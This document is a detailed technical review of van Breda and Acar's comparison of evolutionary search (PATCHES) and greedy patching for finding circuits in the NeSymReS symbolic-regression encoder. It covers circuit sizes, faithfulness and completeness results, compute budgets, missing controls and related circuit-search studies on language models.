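Van Breda and Acar ran evolutionary search and greedy patching on the same transformer in the only known direct comparison of the two. Their evolutionary method, PATCHES, found the smaller circuit in 22 of 24 settings. Its circuits had 21% fewer components on average but passed the final tests only slightly more often.

### The model and its task

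Traditional symbolic regression methods start a new search for every data set, often by evolving a population of candidate formulas. Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, trained a transformer called NeSymReS to write the formula directly. They generated formulas with up to three variables, computed data points from each, and trained the model to recover the formula from them. On 52 physics formulas, it matched the evolutionary method's best accuracy more than a thousand times faster.

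The model's encoder condenses the data points into a fixed number of vectors. Its decoder uses these vectors to output the formula one symbol at a time, with each operator before its arguments, so sin(x₁) + x₂ becomes "+ sin x₁ x₂". The decoder outputs a placeholder for each numerical constant, and a separate optimisation routine fits the values afterwards.

Van Breda and Acar used only formulas without constants, because constants are fitted by a routine outside the transformer. The model solved 61.3% of 10,000 random formulas of this kind. It was particularly bad at logarithms, which appeared 56 times in the formulas it solved and 1,676 times in those for which it produced no usable answer.

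Both searches covered only the encoder, and the decoder always ran unpatched. A sine circuit in this experiment is therefore the part of the encoder that provides the information the decoder needs to output "sin". The circuit doesn't show how the decoder uses that information.

### Where the 117 components come from

The encoder is a set transformer, an architecture that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) designed in *Set Transformer* for inputs with no natural order, such as data points. Each position holds one point. If every point attended to every other, each head would compute 250,000 attention weights for 500 points. The set transformer instead passes information through a small number of learned vectors called inducing points, of which NeSymReS has 50. In each layer, one attention block collects information from the data points into the inducing points, and a second block passes it back.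 Each head then needs only 500 × 50 = 25,000 weights.

Every attention block has eight heads and one MLP block, and van Breda and Acar describe six layers. After the last layer, one more attention block gathers the result into the vectors that the decoder reads. This gives

6 layers × 2 attention blocks × (8 heads + 1 MLP block) = 108

108 + 8 heads + 1 MLP block in the final attention block = 117

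The number of layers needs checking, because Biggio and colleagues list five, as does *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025), a later study of the same model. Five layers would make only 99 components. But two of the greedy circuits contain 103 and 110 components, so the encoder that van Breda and Acar searched must have been larger than that. The total of 117 also fits their statement that circuits make up 40% to 78% of the model. Their smallest circuit has 47 components and their largest 91, and

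47 / 117 = 40% and 91 / 117 = 78%

With 99 components, the range would have been 47% to 92%.

### The design of the experiment

The experiment covers eight operators: addition, multiplication, power, exponential, logarithm, sine, cosine and tangent. For each one, van Breda and Acar collected 500 formulas that contain the operator and that the model solves correctly. They used 100 for discovery and held out the other 400 for testing. The full model has a top-3 accuracy of 1.00 for every operator, probably because they chose only formulas it solves. This selection must also have made logarithms laborious to collect, since at a rate of 56 per 10,000 random formulas, 500 solved examples would take about 90,000 attempts.

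Combining two kinds of patching (mean and resample) with two kinds of score (accuracy and logits) gives up to four settings per operator. Mean patching was uninformative for addition and multiplication, because a circuit with no components passed. For power and the exponential, van Breda and Acar ran only mean patching, to save computation. They ran both searches in the remaining 24 settings. They also ran PATCHES in four settings where the stand-in values came from formulas with one specific other operator, such as cosine in place of sine, which brought its total to 28 circuits.

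The faithfulness limit is 0.10 below the full model's score, and under accuracy scoring it applies to all three accuracies. The completeness limit is a top-3 accuracy of 0.25. Van Breda and Acar chose both limits by trial. They focused on top-3 accuracy because NeSymReS normally keeps several candidate formulas while it writes, and the correct one is usually among the first three. The third criterion, one-step minimality, hardly separates the two methods, since both end with greedy sweeps. PATCHES had a much larger budget, with 10,000 masks per run.

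### The sine circuit from start to finish

For the sine circuit, van Breda and Acar collected 500 formulas that contain a sine but no cosine. Sine and cosine differ only by a shift, so including formulas with both could make it unclear which function a circuit is for.

The task suits the method, because mean patching the whole encoder lowers top-3 accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00.

PATCHES then searched for a small circuit on the 100 discovery formulas, using accuracy as the score, and returned one with 57 components. On these formulas, its top-1 accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.65 for the full model. The table shows how this circuit and two others for the sine performed on the held-out formulas, all with mean patching:

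| Circuit | Components | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-3 with the circuit patched out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full encoder | 117 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PATCHES, accuracy scoring | 57 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy patching, accuracy scoring | 56 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| PATCHES, logit scoring | 52 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The 57-component circuit is faithful and complete. Greedy patching found a 56-component circuit that also passes, although its top-3 accuracy is exactly at the limit.

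The last row shows that neither search found the smallest circuit. PATCHES found the 52-component circuit while optimising the logit score, but that circuit also meets all three accuracy thresholds on both the discovery set and the held-out formulas. The accuracy search ranks circuits that meet every threshold only by size, so it would have ranked this circuit above the 57-component one. With 10,000 masks, the PATCHES accuracy search therefore ended at least five components above the best possible result for its fitness function.

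### Circuit sizes in the 24 settings

Each cell gives the number of components in the PATCHES circuit, followed by the number in the greedy circuit:

| Operator | Mean, accuracy | Mean, logits | Resample, accuracy | Resample, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | not run | not run | 57 / 87 | 67 / 94 |
| Multiplication | not run | not run | 61 / 92 | 65 / 99 |
| Power | 88 / 99 | 91 / 110 | not run | not run |
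| Exponential | 58 / 75 | 61 / 86 | not run | not run |
| Logarithm | 50 / 87 | 47 / 76 | 84 / 86 | 47 / 77 |
| Sine | 57 / 56 | 52 / 60 | 63 / 72 | 62 / 72 |
| Cosine | 61 / 75 | 77 / 87 | 77 / 90 | 81 / 103 |
| Tangent | 65 / 79 | 66 / 66 | 76 / 80 | 63 / 91 |

The PATCHES circuit is smaller than the greedy patching circuit in 22 settings, the same size in one (tangent with mean patching and logits, at 66 components) and larger in one (the sine circuit above). PATCHES circuits average 65.7 components, which is 17.6 (21%) fewer than the average of 83.3 for greedy patching. These averages are calculated from the circuit sizes that van Breda and Acar list, as are the pass counts below unless stated otherwise.

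How much smaller the PATCHES circuits are varies widely. The difference reaches 37 components for the logarithm with mean patching and accuracy as the score, where PATCHES finds a circuit of 50 components and greedy patching one of 87. With resample patching and the same score, the difference for the logarithm is only two. The difference is smallest for the sine, for which greedy patching already finds fairly small circuits, and is about 30 components for addition and multiplication. The two largest greedy circuits, with 103 and 110 components, leave out so little of the encoder that they hardly narrow down where the computation takes place.

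Van Breda and Acar attribute the larger greedy circuits to early removals that trap the search in a local optimum. The circuit sizes fit this explanation but don't show why the search gets trapped. Circuits of these sizes could result from removing components in a poor order or from components that cancel each other out.

Even the PATCHES circuits are large, with the smallest containing 40% of the encoder. Van Breda and Acar suggest this is because having only about 20 output symbols leads the model to spread information over many components. They add that similar densities occur in the sequence continuation tasks that Lan and colleagues studied, but the densities reported there are lower. The three circuits in GPT-2 small contain 14, 19 and 13 of the 144 attention heads. Even if each circuit also included all 12 MLP blocks, none would exceed 20% of the model's components. In Llama-2-7B,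 the circuits contain about 80 to 90 of the 1,024 heads.

The components in the PATCHES circuits come from all parts of the encoder. Only the MLP block of the final attention block appears in every circuit, which makes sense because the encoder's output reaches the decoder through it. The circuits for sine, cosine and tangent are no more similar to each other than to those for addition or power.

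Circuits also use the second attention block of a layer more than the first. Van Breda and Acar attribute this to a connection that bypasses the first block and lets the model do without it. But in the design by Lee and colleagues, that connection carries only the inducing points, which are the same for every input, so it can't replace the information the first block collects. A simpler explanation may be that the first block affects the data points only through the second.

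Van Breda and Acar also searched for a circuit for monomials, formulas with a single product such as 3x²y. PATCHES found a passing circuit with 69 components, but some of its heads could be swapped for others, which gave five working circuits in all. They did not run greedy patching on this task.

### How many circuits pass the tests

Van Breda and Acar count 13 of the 28 PATCHES circuits as correct, meaning faithful, complete and minimal. Of the other 15, five fail only on faithfulness, five only on completeness, and five on both.

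One of the 13, the tangent circuit from mean patching with accuracy scoring, is doubtful. Its top-1 accuracy on held-out formulas is 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the full model, and this gap of 0.12 exceeds the limit. Van Breda and Acar reject a cosine circuit that misses only the top-1 limit, so by the same standard the tangent circuit should fail too, which leaves 12.

They also test both methods' circuits on new formulas, and name two greedy circuits that were incorrect on the held-out set while the matching PATCHES circuits passed. The first, the logarithm circuit, fails clearly. It has 87 components and a top-2 accuracy of 0.47, compared with 0.62 for the full model, while the PATCHES circuit for the same setting passes with 50 components. The second, the sine circuit from resample patching and logits, fails narrowly. It has 72 components and scores 0.59, just below the limit of 0.60,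 while the PATCHES circuit has 62 components and scores 0.60.

Applying the same limits to all 24 matched settings, and letting a shortfall of exactly 0.10 pass, gives a more even picture:

| Held-out result | PATCHES | Greedy patching |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Faithful and complete | 12 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Faithful and complete, without power | 10 of 22 | 9 of 22 |

All 24 PATCHES circuits were faithful on the discovery set, so a third of them stopped being faithful on new formulas. PATCHES generalises slightly better than greedy patching by this count, but neither method generalises reliably. In three settings, only the greedy circuit passes: tangent with mean patching and accuracy, and sine and cosine with resample patching and accuracy. The greedy circuits are larger in all three, so the extra components may have helped them pass.

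The last row leaves out power because its completeness results are hard to interpret. Top-3 accuracy for power is 1.00 even with the whole encoder mean-patched. Patching out the two greedy circuits leaves only 18 and 7 components running, and top-3 accuracy is still 1.00, so both circuits fail the completeness test. Patching out the smaller PATCHES circuit leaves 29 components running, yet accuracy falls to 0.00. The greedy circuits may have failed because they were so large that removing them left the model close to its fully patched state, rather than because they lacked something the behaviour depends on.

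In the six settings where both methods produced a correct circuit, the circuits from PATCHES averaged 62.5 components and those from greedy patching averaged 76.2, a reduction of 18%. The size advantage of PATCHES therefore doesn't come only from cutting circuits down until they stop working on new formulas.

### Why addition and multiplication fail on completeness

Resample patching the whole encoder barely affects addition or multiplication, which stay at 0.99 and 1.00. Both operators are so common in the training formulas that the model tends to predict them whatever the data points are. To pass the completeness test, a circuit would have to do far more damage when patched out than patching the whole encoder does. This is possible, since a partly patched model can do worse than a fully patched one on the power operator. But none of the addition or multiplication circuits from either method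 comes close to passing, with scores of 0.99 and 1.00.

These results also depend on the choice of top-3 accuracy. When everything is resample-patched, the model ranks addition first for only 16% of formulas, compared with 93% normally, so the encoder clearly matters for choosing addition over other symbols. Patching out the four PATCHES circuits lowers the logit score to between 0.18 and 0.23, below 0.25. The two addition circuits would then pass every test, while the two multiplication circuits would still fail on faithfulness.

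The logarithm has the same problem with resample patching, though less severely. Top-3 accuracy remains at 0.54 when everything is patched, and the two PATCHES circuits leave it at 0.52 and 0.53. Ten of the 28 circuits fail on completeness, and for nine of them the fully patched model is already above the limit. The exception is the sine circuit that scored 0.28, but patching the whole encoder would still have given 0.24, so the circuit had almost no room to pass.

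### Mean patching gives smaller circuits

Van Breda and Acar ran both mean and resample patching for four operators: cosine, logarithm, sine and tangent. The circuits found with PATCHES for these operators average 59 components under mean patching and 69 under resample patching. Those found with greedy patching average 73 and 84. Changing the stand-in values therefore changes the average circuit size by about ten components, more than half the average difference between the two search methods.

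Van Breda and Acar's explanation is that resampled values come from formulas without the target operator, so a component patched in this way carries evidence for a different formula, which the circuit has to outweigh. An average over many formulas doesn't favour any one of them, so a smaller circuit can be enough. For PATCHES, resample patching gives the larger circuit in six of the eight pairs. The other two pairs both use logits. For the logarithm, both kinds of patching lead to 47 components, and for the tangent, the resample circuit is smaller by three.

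PATCHES circuits from mean and resample patching differ much more in correctness than in size. Van Breda and Acar count 11 of the 12 mean-patched circuits as correct, but only 2 of the 12 resample-patched ones. Four of the ten incorrect resample-patched circuits are for addition and multiplication, which have no mean-patched circuits for comparison. For the four operators with both kinds of circuit, the counts are eight of eight for mean patching and two of eight for resample patching.

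The four circuits that use stand-in values from formulas with one particular other operator did worst: they contain between 69 and 79 components, and none is correct. This is probably because these values preserve much of the original behaviour. For example, when every component has values from cosine formulas, the model still ranks the sine among its first three choices for 70% of formulas.

Van Breda and Acar recommend mean patching because it takes less computation and more often gives small, correct circuits. That is a sensible choice for their experiment, but a smaller circuit under mean patching isn't evidence of a better search, because the test may have been easier to pass.

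### Ranking components by their individual effects

Van Breda and Acar also tried a third method that needs much less computation, which is to measure each component once and keep the ones that matter most. They patched each of the 117 components on its own, with the rest of the model intact, and ranked them by how much the score changed. Then they patched everything and restored the components one at a time, most important first, until the score reached the threshold. They call the method direct logit attribution, although that name more often refers to calculating a component's contribution to the logits without patching anything.

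The method failed to produce a small circuit. For the sine with mean patching, restoring the first 50 components didn't improve the score, and the circuit needed almost the whole encoder to become faithful. PATCHES had found a faithful circuit with 52 components for the same operator, so the ranking must have placed some of these near the bottom. With resample patching, the score rose earlier, but the circuit still needed many components. Results for the exponential were similar.

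A component's individual effect depends on which other components are running, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Restoring components one at a time creates another problem, because a component that works only together with others has no effect until they are restored too.

Lan and colleagues provide figures that show how far a ranking can shift. They removed individual heads from GPT-2 small when it was continuing numerals, first from the full model and then from the combined circuit for their three tasks. These are the drops in score for the five heads they consider most important:

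| Head | Removed from the full model | Removed from the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 44.3% |
| 7.11 | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| 9.1 | 8.8% | 34.9% |
| 4.4 | 13.1% | 33.2% |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 27.8% |

Of the five heads, head 0.1 matters least in the full model and most in the circuit. Lan and colleagues suggest that when this head is missing, the full model has backup routes for numerals that take over.

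Van Breda and Acar also tested whether one could recognise circuit components by the information they contain. For each circuit, they picked ten components inside it and ten outside, and trained small classifiers to predict from a component's output whether the formula contained the target operator. Average accuracy was between 88% and 98% both inside and outside the circuits. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the 28 circuits, both for the logarithm, and with 28 tests one or two such results could easily occur by chance. Information about the operator seems to be present almost everywhere in the encoder, including in components that the model doesn't need when it writes the symbol.

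## What the comparison does not control for

PATCHES found the smaller circuit in 22 of 24 settings, but it also tested far more masks than greedy patching. Some of its lead may therefore come from extra computation rather than a better search method.

### Unequal budgets

A PATCHES run scores 10,000 masks on 100 formulas each, which adds up to about a million forward passes (one pass is one run of the model on one input). Greedy patching needs at most 117 tests per sweep. Van Breda and Acar don't report the number of sweeps, but four would take fewer than 470 tests:

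| Search | Masks tested | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy patching, one sweep | up to 117 | up to 11,700 |
| Greedy patching, four sweeps | up to 468 | up to 46,800 |
| Greedy patching down to 83 components, one removal per sweep | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| PATCHES, without the final greedy sweeps | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The third row is a worst case for a greedy circuit of average size, and even that takes about a third as much compute as PATCHES. If four sweeps are typical, one could do about 20 greedy runs with the compute of one PATCHES run, each in a different random order, and keep the smallest circuit.

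How much this would help depends on how much circuit size varies with the order. If the sizes roughly follow a normal distribution, the smallest of 20 will be about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation would have to be about 9 components to make up the average difference of 17.6. That seems high, given that the alternative circuits Lan and colleagues found in GPT-2 small differed only slightly, but nobody has measured it for the symbolic regression encoder.

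The same budget would also be enough for a more careful greedy search, which tests every remaining component at each step and removes the one whose removal harms the score least. Going from 117 components to none takes 6,903 tests. This search doesn't depend on an arbitrary order, and it gives a whole curve of circuit size against score. It could still get stuck on components that cancel each other.

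Greedy search that tests many candidates before each removal quickly needs too many evaluations in larger networks. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for small working subsets in models based on the wiring of real brains, and gives each search it compares the same number of mask evaluations. Its greedy search tries 32 candidates per removal, so 400 evaluations allow only about twelve removals. In an encoder with 117 components, 10,000 tests are plenty for any of these greedy methods.

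Running time is also a reasonable basis for comparison, alongside the number of forward passes. The 40 masks in a generation can run in parallel, while each greedy test has to wait for the previous result. With enough hardware, PATCHES might take no longer than a single greedy run. But separate greedy runs can also execute in parallel, so this doesn't justify comparing PATCHES with only one of them.

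Research on a different kind of evolutionary search shows how much a comparison can depend on the way it measures search effort. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compares language models that improve programs over many generations with models that write each program from scratch. Writing from scratch allows five to seven times as many attempts for the same number of tokens. At equal cost, evolution with Claude Haiku 4.5 still won by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that no three form a small triangle, but only by 1% to 7% on packing circles.

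### Missing controls

Several other runs would help explain where the difference in size comes from:

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Greedy patching in 20 random orders | How much of the difference is due to an unlucky order |
| Greedy patching that always makes the least harmful removal | Whether a better greedy rule is enough |
| Random masks of various sizes | Whether CMA-ES gains from learning or only from testing many masks |
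| Masks trained by gradient descent | Whether a method that uses gradients finds equally small circuits for less |
| Several PATCHES runs with different seeds | How much the result varies by chance |
| CMA-ES without the covariance matrix | Whether learning which components go together contributes anything |

Van Breda and Acar report none of these runs, and no later version of their paper that includes them seems to be public. The code doesn't seem to be public either, so other researchers would probably have to rebuild PATCHES to do the runs themselves.

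Random search is probably the weakest competitor. Suppose a behaviour requires 30 particular components. A mask that keeps each component with 50% probability contains all 30 only about once in a billion draws. Raising the probability to 75% improves this to 1 in 5,600, or about two masks in a budget of 10,000. But masks that contain all 30 would then have 95 components on average, compared with 83 for greedy circuits. Random search would do better if fewer components were required, or if it finished with greedy sweeps, as PATCHES does.

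Random masks can also help check that a circuit of a given size is hard to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. For the sine circuit, testing 100 random masks with 57 components would take 10,000 forward passes, 1% of a PATCHES run. The first generation of PATCHES already contains 40 masks of about this size, so their scores would have provided a check without extra computation.

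Gradient training needs a score that changes smoothly, so it could use logits but not accuracy. A training step takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, so the PATCHES budget would allow about 3,300 steps on all 100 formulas. However, rounding the trained mask values to on or off might break the circuit, whereas a few greedy sweeps from the full model would not.

Repeating PATCHES with other seeds is unlikely to overturn the overall result. Its circuits are smaller on average than greedy patching's for all eight operators, which would happen once in 256 cases if each method were equally likely to win on each operator and the operators were independent. They aren't fully independent, because they share one model. Seeds matter more for single settings, such as the sine, where greedy patching's circuit was smaller by one component. Van Breda and Acar trained their probing classifiers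 with ten seeds each but list only one search result per setting.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that in searches where language models evolve programs, a few lucky seeds can determine which method appears best, and on some tasks the leading method changes as the budget grows. Comparing methods at a single budget with a single seed can therefore be misleading, even when each method gets the same number of attempts.

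Tuning may also have favoured PATCHES. Van Breda and Acar set its number of candidates per generation to 40 after preliminary tests, but don't mention similar tests for greedy patching. A different order within each layer might have been worth trying with greedy patching, since it improved the results of Conmy and colleagues on one task.

### Testing cheap methods first

Kumaresan (2026), in *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, proposes running cheap alternatives before building an evolutionary search at all. The rule concerns evolutionary searches wrapped around the ordinary training of a neural network, which often cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. It uses the ratio

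R = s / G

where s is the improvement from the best method that computes its answer in one go from gradients or similar statistics, and G is the best improvement from any cheap method. If R is at least 90%, the rule is to skip the evolutionary search.

One of Kumaresan's projects used evolution to search for masks that would protect a fine-tuned language model from random changes to its weights. Fresh random masks preserved more of the model's performance than the evolved ones (0.906 versus 0.805). In a follow-up, masks computed directly from gradients did better than training without a mask, so Kumaresan abandoned the planned evolutionary search. The preliminary tests took 50 to 70 hours on one GPU, and the search would have taken an estimated 400 or more.

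The test closest to circuit search was to choose and order eight examples from a pool of 64 for a language model's prompt, so that it would classify news articles more accurately. Like circuit search, this requires choosing a subset with no gradient available. Greedy and beam search with restarts reached an accuracy of 0.762. (Beam search keeps several partial solutions instead of one.) That was 97% of the 0.785 that random search reached with the larger budget intended for evolution, so Kumaresan again didn't build the evolutionary search.

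This evidence is limited because all the projects come from one laboratory, the prompt test used a single seed, and the other results rest on two or three. More importantly, the prompt test never ran an evolutionary search, so it can't show that evolution would have failed to beat 0.785. Kumaresan also planned a test on circuit discovery but had not run it when the paper appeared in June 2026, and no result seems to have followed.

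The 90% threshold can also hide useful gains. *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (2026) used evolution to choose which blocks to skip when a vision-language model processes an image. With eight blocks skipped, the evolved choice reached 75.91% accuracy, compared with 72.37% for ranking the blocks by their individual effects and 46.96% for random choices. The ranking reached 95% of the evolved accuracy, so someone applying a 90% rule to these raw figures would have decided against a search that gained 3.5 percentage points. With only four blocks skipped, the gain was 1.0 point, which suggests that evolution helps more when many removals have to work together. But ranking is a weaker baseline than greedy patching because it never measures how removals combine.

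Adapting the rule to circuits is simple if the improvement is the number of components removed. On average, greedy patching removed 33.7 of the 117 components and PATCHES removed 51.3, which makes the ratio

33.7 / 51.3 ≈ 66%

This is far below 90%, so a single greedy run would not have justified skipping PATCHES. Twenty runs might have, but only if their best circuits averaged 71 components or fewer. That target is demanding, and the comparison would be much more convincing if greedy patching had failed to reach it.

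### Choosing the best of thousands of masks

Searching through many masks risks overfitting, that is, choosing a circuit that does well on the discovery formulas by chance but not on others. For the sine, a circuit needs a top-1 accuracy of 0.55 on the 100 discovery formulas. A circuit with a true accuracy of 0.45 has only about a 3% chance of passing by luck, but among 100 such circuits with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. Since PATCHES selects the smallest circuit that passes, it would choose a lucky small circuit over a larger one that really works.

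Judging by the published scores, this effect appears modest. The full model's own accuracy differs between the two sets of formulas (0.65 and 0.73 for the sine), so circuits should be judged by how far they fall short of the full model on each set. In the 12 logit settings, the average shortfall in the logit score grew from 0.08 on the discovery formulas to 0.09 on the held-out ones. In the 12 accuracy settings, the average shortfall in top-1 accuracy grew from 0.03 to 0.06, with increases in ten of the 12. Van Breda and Acar are therefore right that the scores are similar.

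Even so, a third of these circuits stopped being faithful on the held-out formulas. Many had only just passed on the discovery set, so a small drop was enough to make them fail.

Greedy patching did no better, even though PATCHES tested many more masks. One reason may be that masks late in a PATCHES run differ in only a few components and succeed or fail on mostly the same formulas, so ten thousand masks give far fewer than ten thousand separate chances to pass by luck. Greedy patching also favors circuits that pass by luck, because it keeps removing components until removing more would miss the threshold. Keeping the smallest circuit from 20 greedy runs would increase this effect, so a fair comparison would need a third set of formulas for choosing among finished circuits.

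Another precaution would be to draw a different 100 formulas from a larger pool for each generation. This would require no additional forward passes per generation, and a circuit could no longer survive for long by doing well on one particular sample. CMA-ES can handle some noise in its rankings, although the search might need more generations.

### Circuits that change from run to run

Good held-out scores don't mean that another search would find the same circuit. Van Breda and Acar's five working circuits for monomials differ in a few heads, and their two sine circuits from mean patching differ in size, with 57 and 52 components. They found no working exchange for their posynomial circuit and call it unique, but a circuit that differs in many places could also work.

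They also report that circuits for the same operator share most of their components, but circuits this large would overlap considerably by chance. Two random circuits with 57 and 52 of the 117 components would share about 25 on average, nearly half of the smaller one. Only overlap above the level expected by chance is evidence of a common mechanism.

The examples used for the search are one source of variation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), any method that estimates importance from a limited set of examples and then makes a yes-or-no choice will be unstable to some degree, but the paper tested only methods based on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) modifies one of these methods so that its circuits vary less between random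 samples of 1,000 prompts. It also found that differently worded prompts for the same task activate different circuits.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy that works with any search method:

1. Make many smaller data sets by deleting each example with some probability p.
2. Search for a circuit on each one.
3. Keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of these circuits.

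If p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, every clear decision to include or exclude a component is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same when any one example is added, removed or replaced. In general, the guarantee covers r changes, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ separately for each language task and reported the best result, so the procedure may shrink circuits less with settings fixed in advance. In GPT-2 small, it reduced the circuit for the "Mary and John" task from 30% of the model's connections to 13% without any loss of accuracy, and the circuit for completing a later year from 4% to 1%.

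The guarantee covers a circuit's stability, not whether it works. The monomial circuit shows how a stable circuit could fail. If different searches choose different heads from an interchangeable group, none of these heads may appear often enough to be kept in the certified circuit, even though the behaviour needs one of them.

The amount of computation PATCHES needs also becomes a serious problem when the search is repeated. Anani and colleagues used 1,000 smaller data sets, and could reuse most of the computation because their search relied on gradients. A thousand PATCHES runs on 40 formulas each would take 400 million forward passes, compared with fewer than 19 million for greedy patching with four sweeps. A few runs would still show which components the search finds repeatedly.

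Circuits that vary between runs may still work the same way. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits found with tokens of similar frequency. Yet circuits did about as well on another run's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Keeping the connections found in most of the runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The researchers conclude that a search picks one of many equivalent circuits, which would make the choice between the five monomial circuits unimportant.

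That conclusion may hold only when the settings stay the same. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, about half of which returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either. The circuits' behaviour was also nearly unrelated, with an agreement score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low overlap is partly due to differences in size, because a circuit of 10 connections can share at most 1% with one of 1,000. The lack of agreement in behaviour is harder to dismiss, although the study covers only one model and one task.

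In Mahale's circuits, the evaluation measure had the largest effect on where in the model the behaviour seemed to take place. The random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, had almost no effect. The stand-in values and corrupted prompts together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size. Van Breda and Acar's comparison keeps the score and the stand-in values the same within each setting, so these choices can't explain why PATCHES finds smaller circuits. But they make it risky to treat an operator's mean-patched and resample-patched circuits as two descriptions of one mechanism.

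## Experiments with other searches on language models

Nobody seems to have published a circuit search on a language model that uses CMA-ES, or that chooses attention heads with a genetic algorithm, so it is unclear whether PATCHES would still outperform greedy patching outside symbolic regression. Researchers have compared other searches with greedy ones on language models, and the alternatives have rarely improved on greedy search in size or faithfulness. Their advantages are mostly speed or the number of different circuits they find.

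### Many circuits for one task in Qwen3-1.7B

Tsui and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning method, MWRL, on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. The model has 476 components (448 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks), about four times as many as the symbolic regression encoder. The tasks came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They used ten subjects, such as astronomy and international law, in which the model nearly always preferred the right letter to a particular wrong one. Each subject had 12 questions for discovery and 24 for testing.

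Patching replaced a component's output with the same component's output on another question from the same subject. The hard threshold described earlier required a circuit's KL divergence to be at most 0.2 times that of the empty circuit, which is equivalent to a score of at least 0.8 on a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

MWRL trains a neural network to propose circuits. Starting from the full model, the network adds or removes one component at a time until it chooses to stop. Its input includes the current mask and an estimate of each component's importance for the subject. The reward compares proposals within a group of 12, so that duplicates and needlessly large circuits get no reward. Training took 4,800 tests across all ten subjects, and the trained network then made 128 proposals per subject. The total of 6,080 tests is only 28% more than one greedy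 sweep per subject would take.

Tsui and colleagues compared MWRL with six other methods. One is their version of greedy patching, which tests components in order of estimated importance. Three others keep the components that rank highest by a gradient-based estimate of importance, by weight size, or by output size. Another trains mask values by gradient descent for 300 steps and keeps the components with the highest values. The last picks components at random.

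| Method | Faithfulness on held-out questions | Share of the model's accuracy kept on discovery questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Greedy patching | 0.42 | 74% |
| MWRL | between 0.3 and 0.4 | similar to greedy patching |
| Three rankings, trained masks, random choice | −0.05 to 0.15 | 18% to 21% |

Greedy patching did best on new questions, but it could stop at any size, while the methods in the last row had to match the size of the smallest MWRL circuit for each subject, roughly a tenth of the model. Some of those methods might have worked with a few more components.

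None of the methods generalised well. Even the 0.42 for greedy patching is far below the 0.8 that a circuit needed on the discovery questions, and twelve questions are probably too few to rule out circuits that succeed by chance. On held-out questions, accuracy ranged from 13% for random and trained masks to 21% for MWRL, compared with 25% for guessing and 64% for the full model. Tsui and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the amount of patching, because random masks led to the same preference for plausible wrong answers.

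The clearest advantage of MWRL is that it finds many circuits for one subject. These are the results for three subjects:

| Circuits found | Median size | Components used in at least one circuit | Components used in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

Most components in each of these circuits are therefore replaceable, even though removing any single component breaks the circuit. A greedy run returns one such circuit and provides no evidence that others exist.

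The circuits still overlap far more than chance would explain. Random circuits of these sizes would together use about 391, 372 and 276 components, and would almost never have one in common. Some of the overlap may come from using the same network to propose them all. The comparison also includes only one greedy circuit per subject, so it is unclear how many circuits greedy patching would have found with different removal orders.

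For Qwen3-8B, which has 1,188 components, Tsui and colleagues narrowed the search in stages. They grouped 24 simple tasks into 12 subtasks and four families, and first searched the whole model for each family's circuits. Each later search was limited to components from the circuits found at the level above. For three individual tasks, this left 63, 81 and 36 components. On average, the components found for a task ranked the right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time on that task, but only 8% of the time on tasks from other families.

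The search found no circuits for grammar, possibly because each stage trained on only 240 proposals. It used greedy patching to shrink the proposed circuits, much as PATCHES does at the end of its run, so the results on the larger model come from both learned and greedy search.

### Removing random groups of heads in Gemma-9B

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) present Search-K-MSHC, an algorithm that removes random groups of heads instead of single ones. They applied it to Google's Gemma-9B language model on three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an equation is correct, and whether a short word problem has the right answer.

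They compress the model's final representation of each example to at most five numbers and train a linear classifier to separate correct examples from incorrect ones. The score is the classifier's accuracy, which does not depend on the model's own answer, so it measures whether the information is present, not whether the model uses it. In the symbolic regression encoder, similar classifiers did nearly as well on components outside the circuits as on those inside.

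Their definition of a minimal sufficient set is also unusual. They look for the smallest set H of heads such that, with H switched off and the rest of the model running, switching any K of its heads back on brings the score up to

U = S(B) + ε · (S(M) − S(B))

Here S(M) is the full model's score and S(B) is the score with all candidate heads switched off. They used K = 10 and ε = 0.25, so any ten heads from the set must recover a quarter of the lost accuracy. Under this definition, the heads must be able to substitute for one another, unlike the components of an irreducible circuit, which are all necessary.

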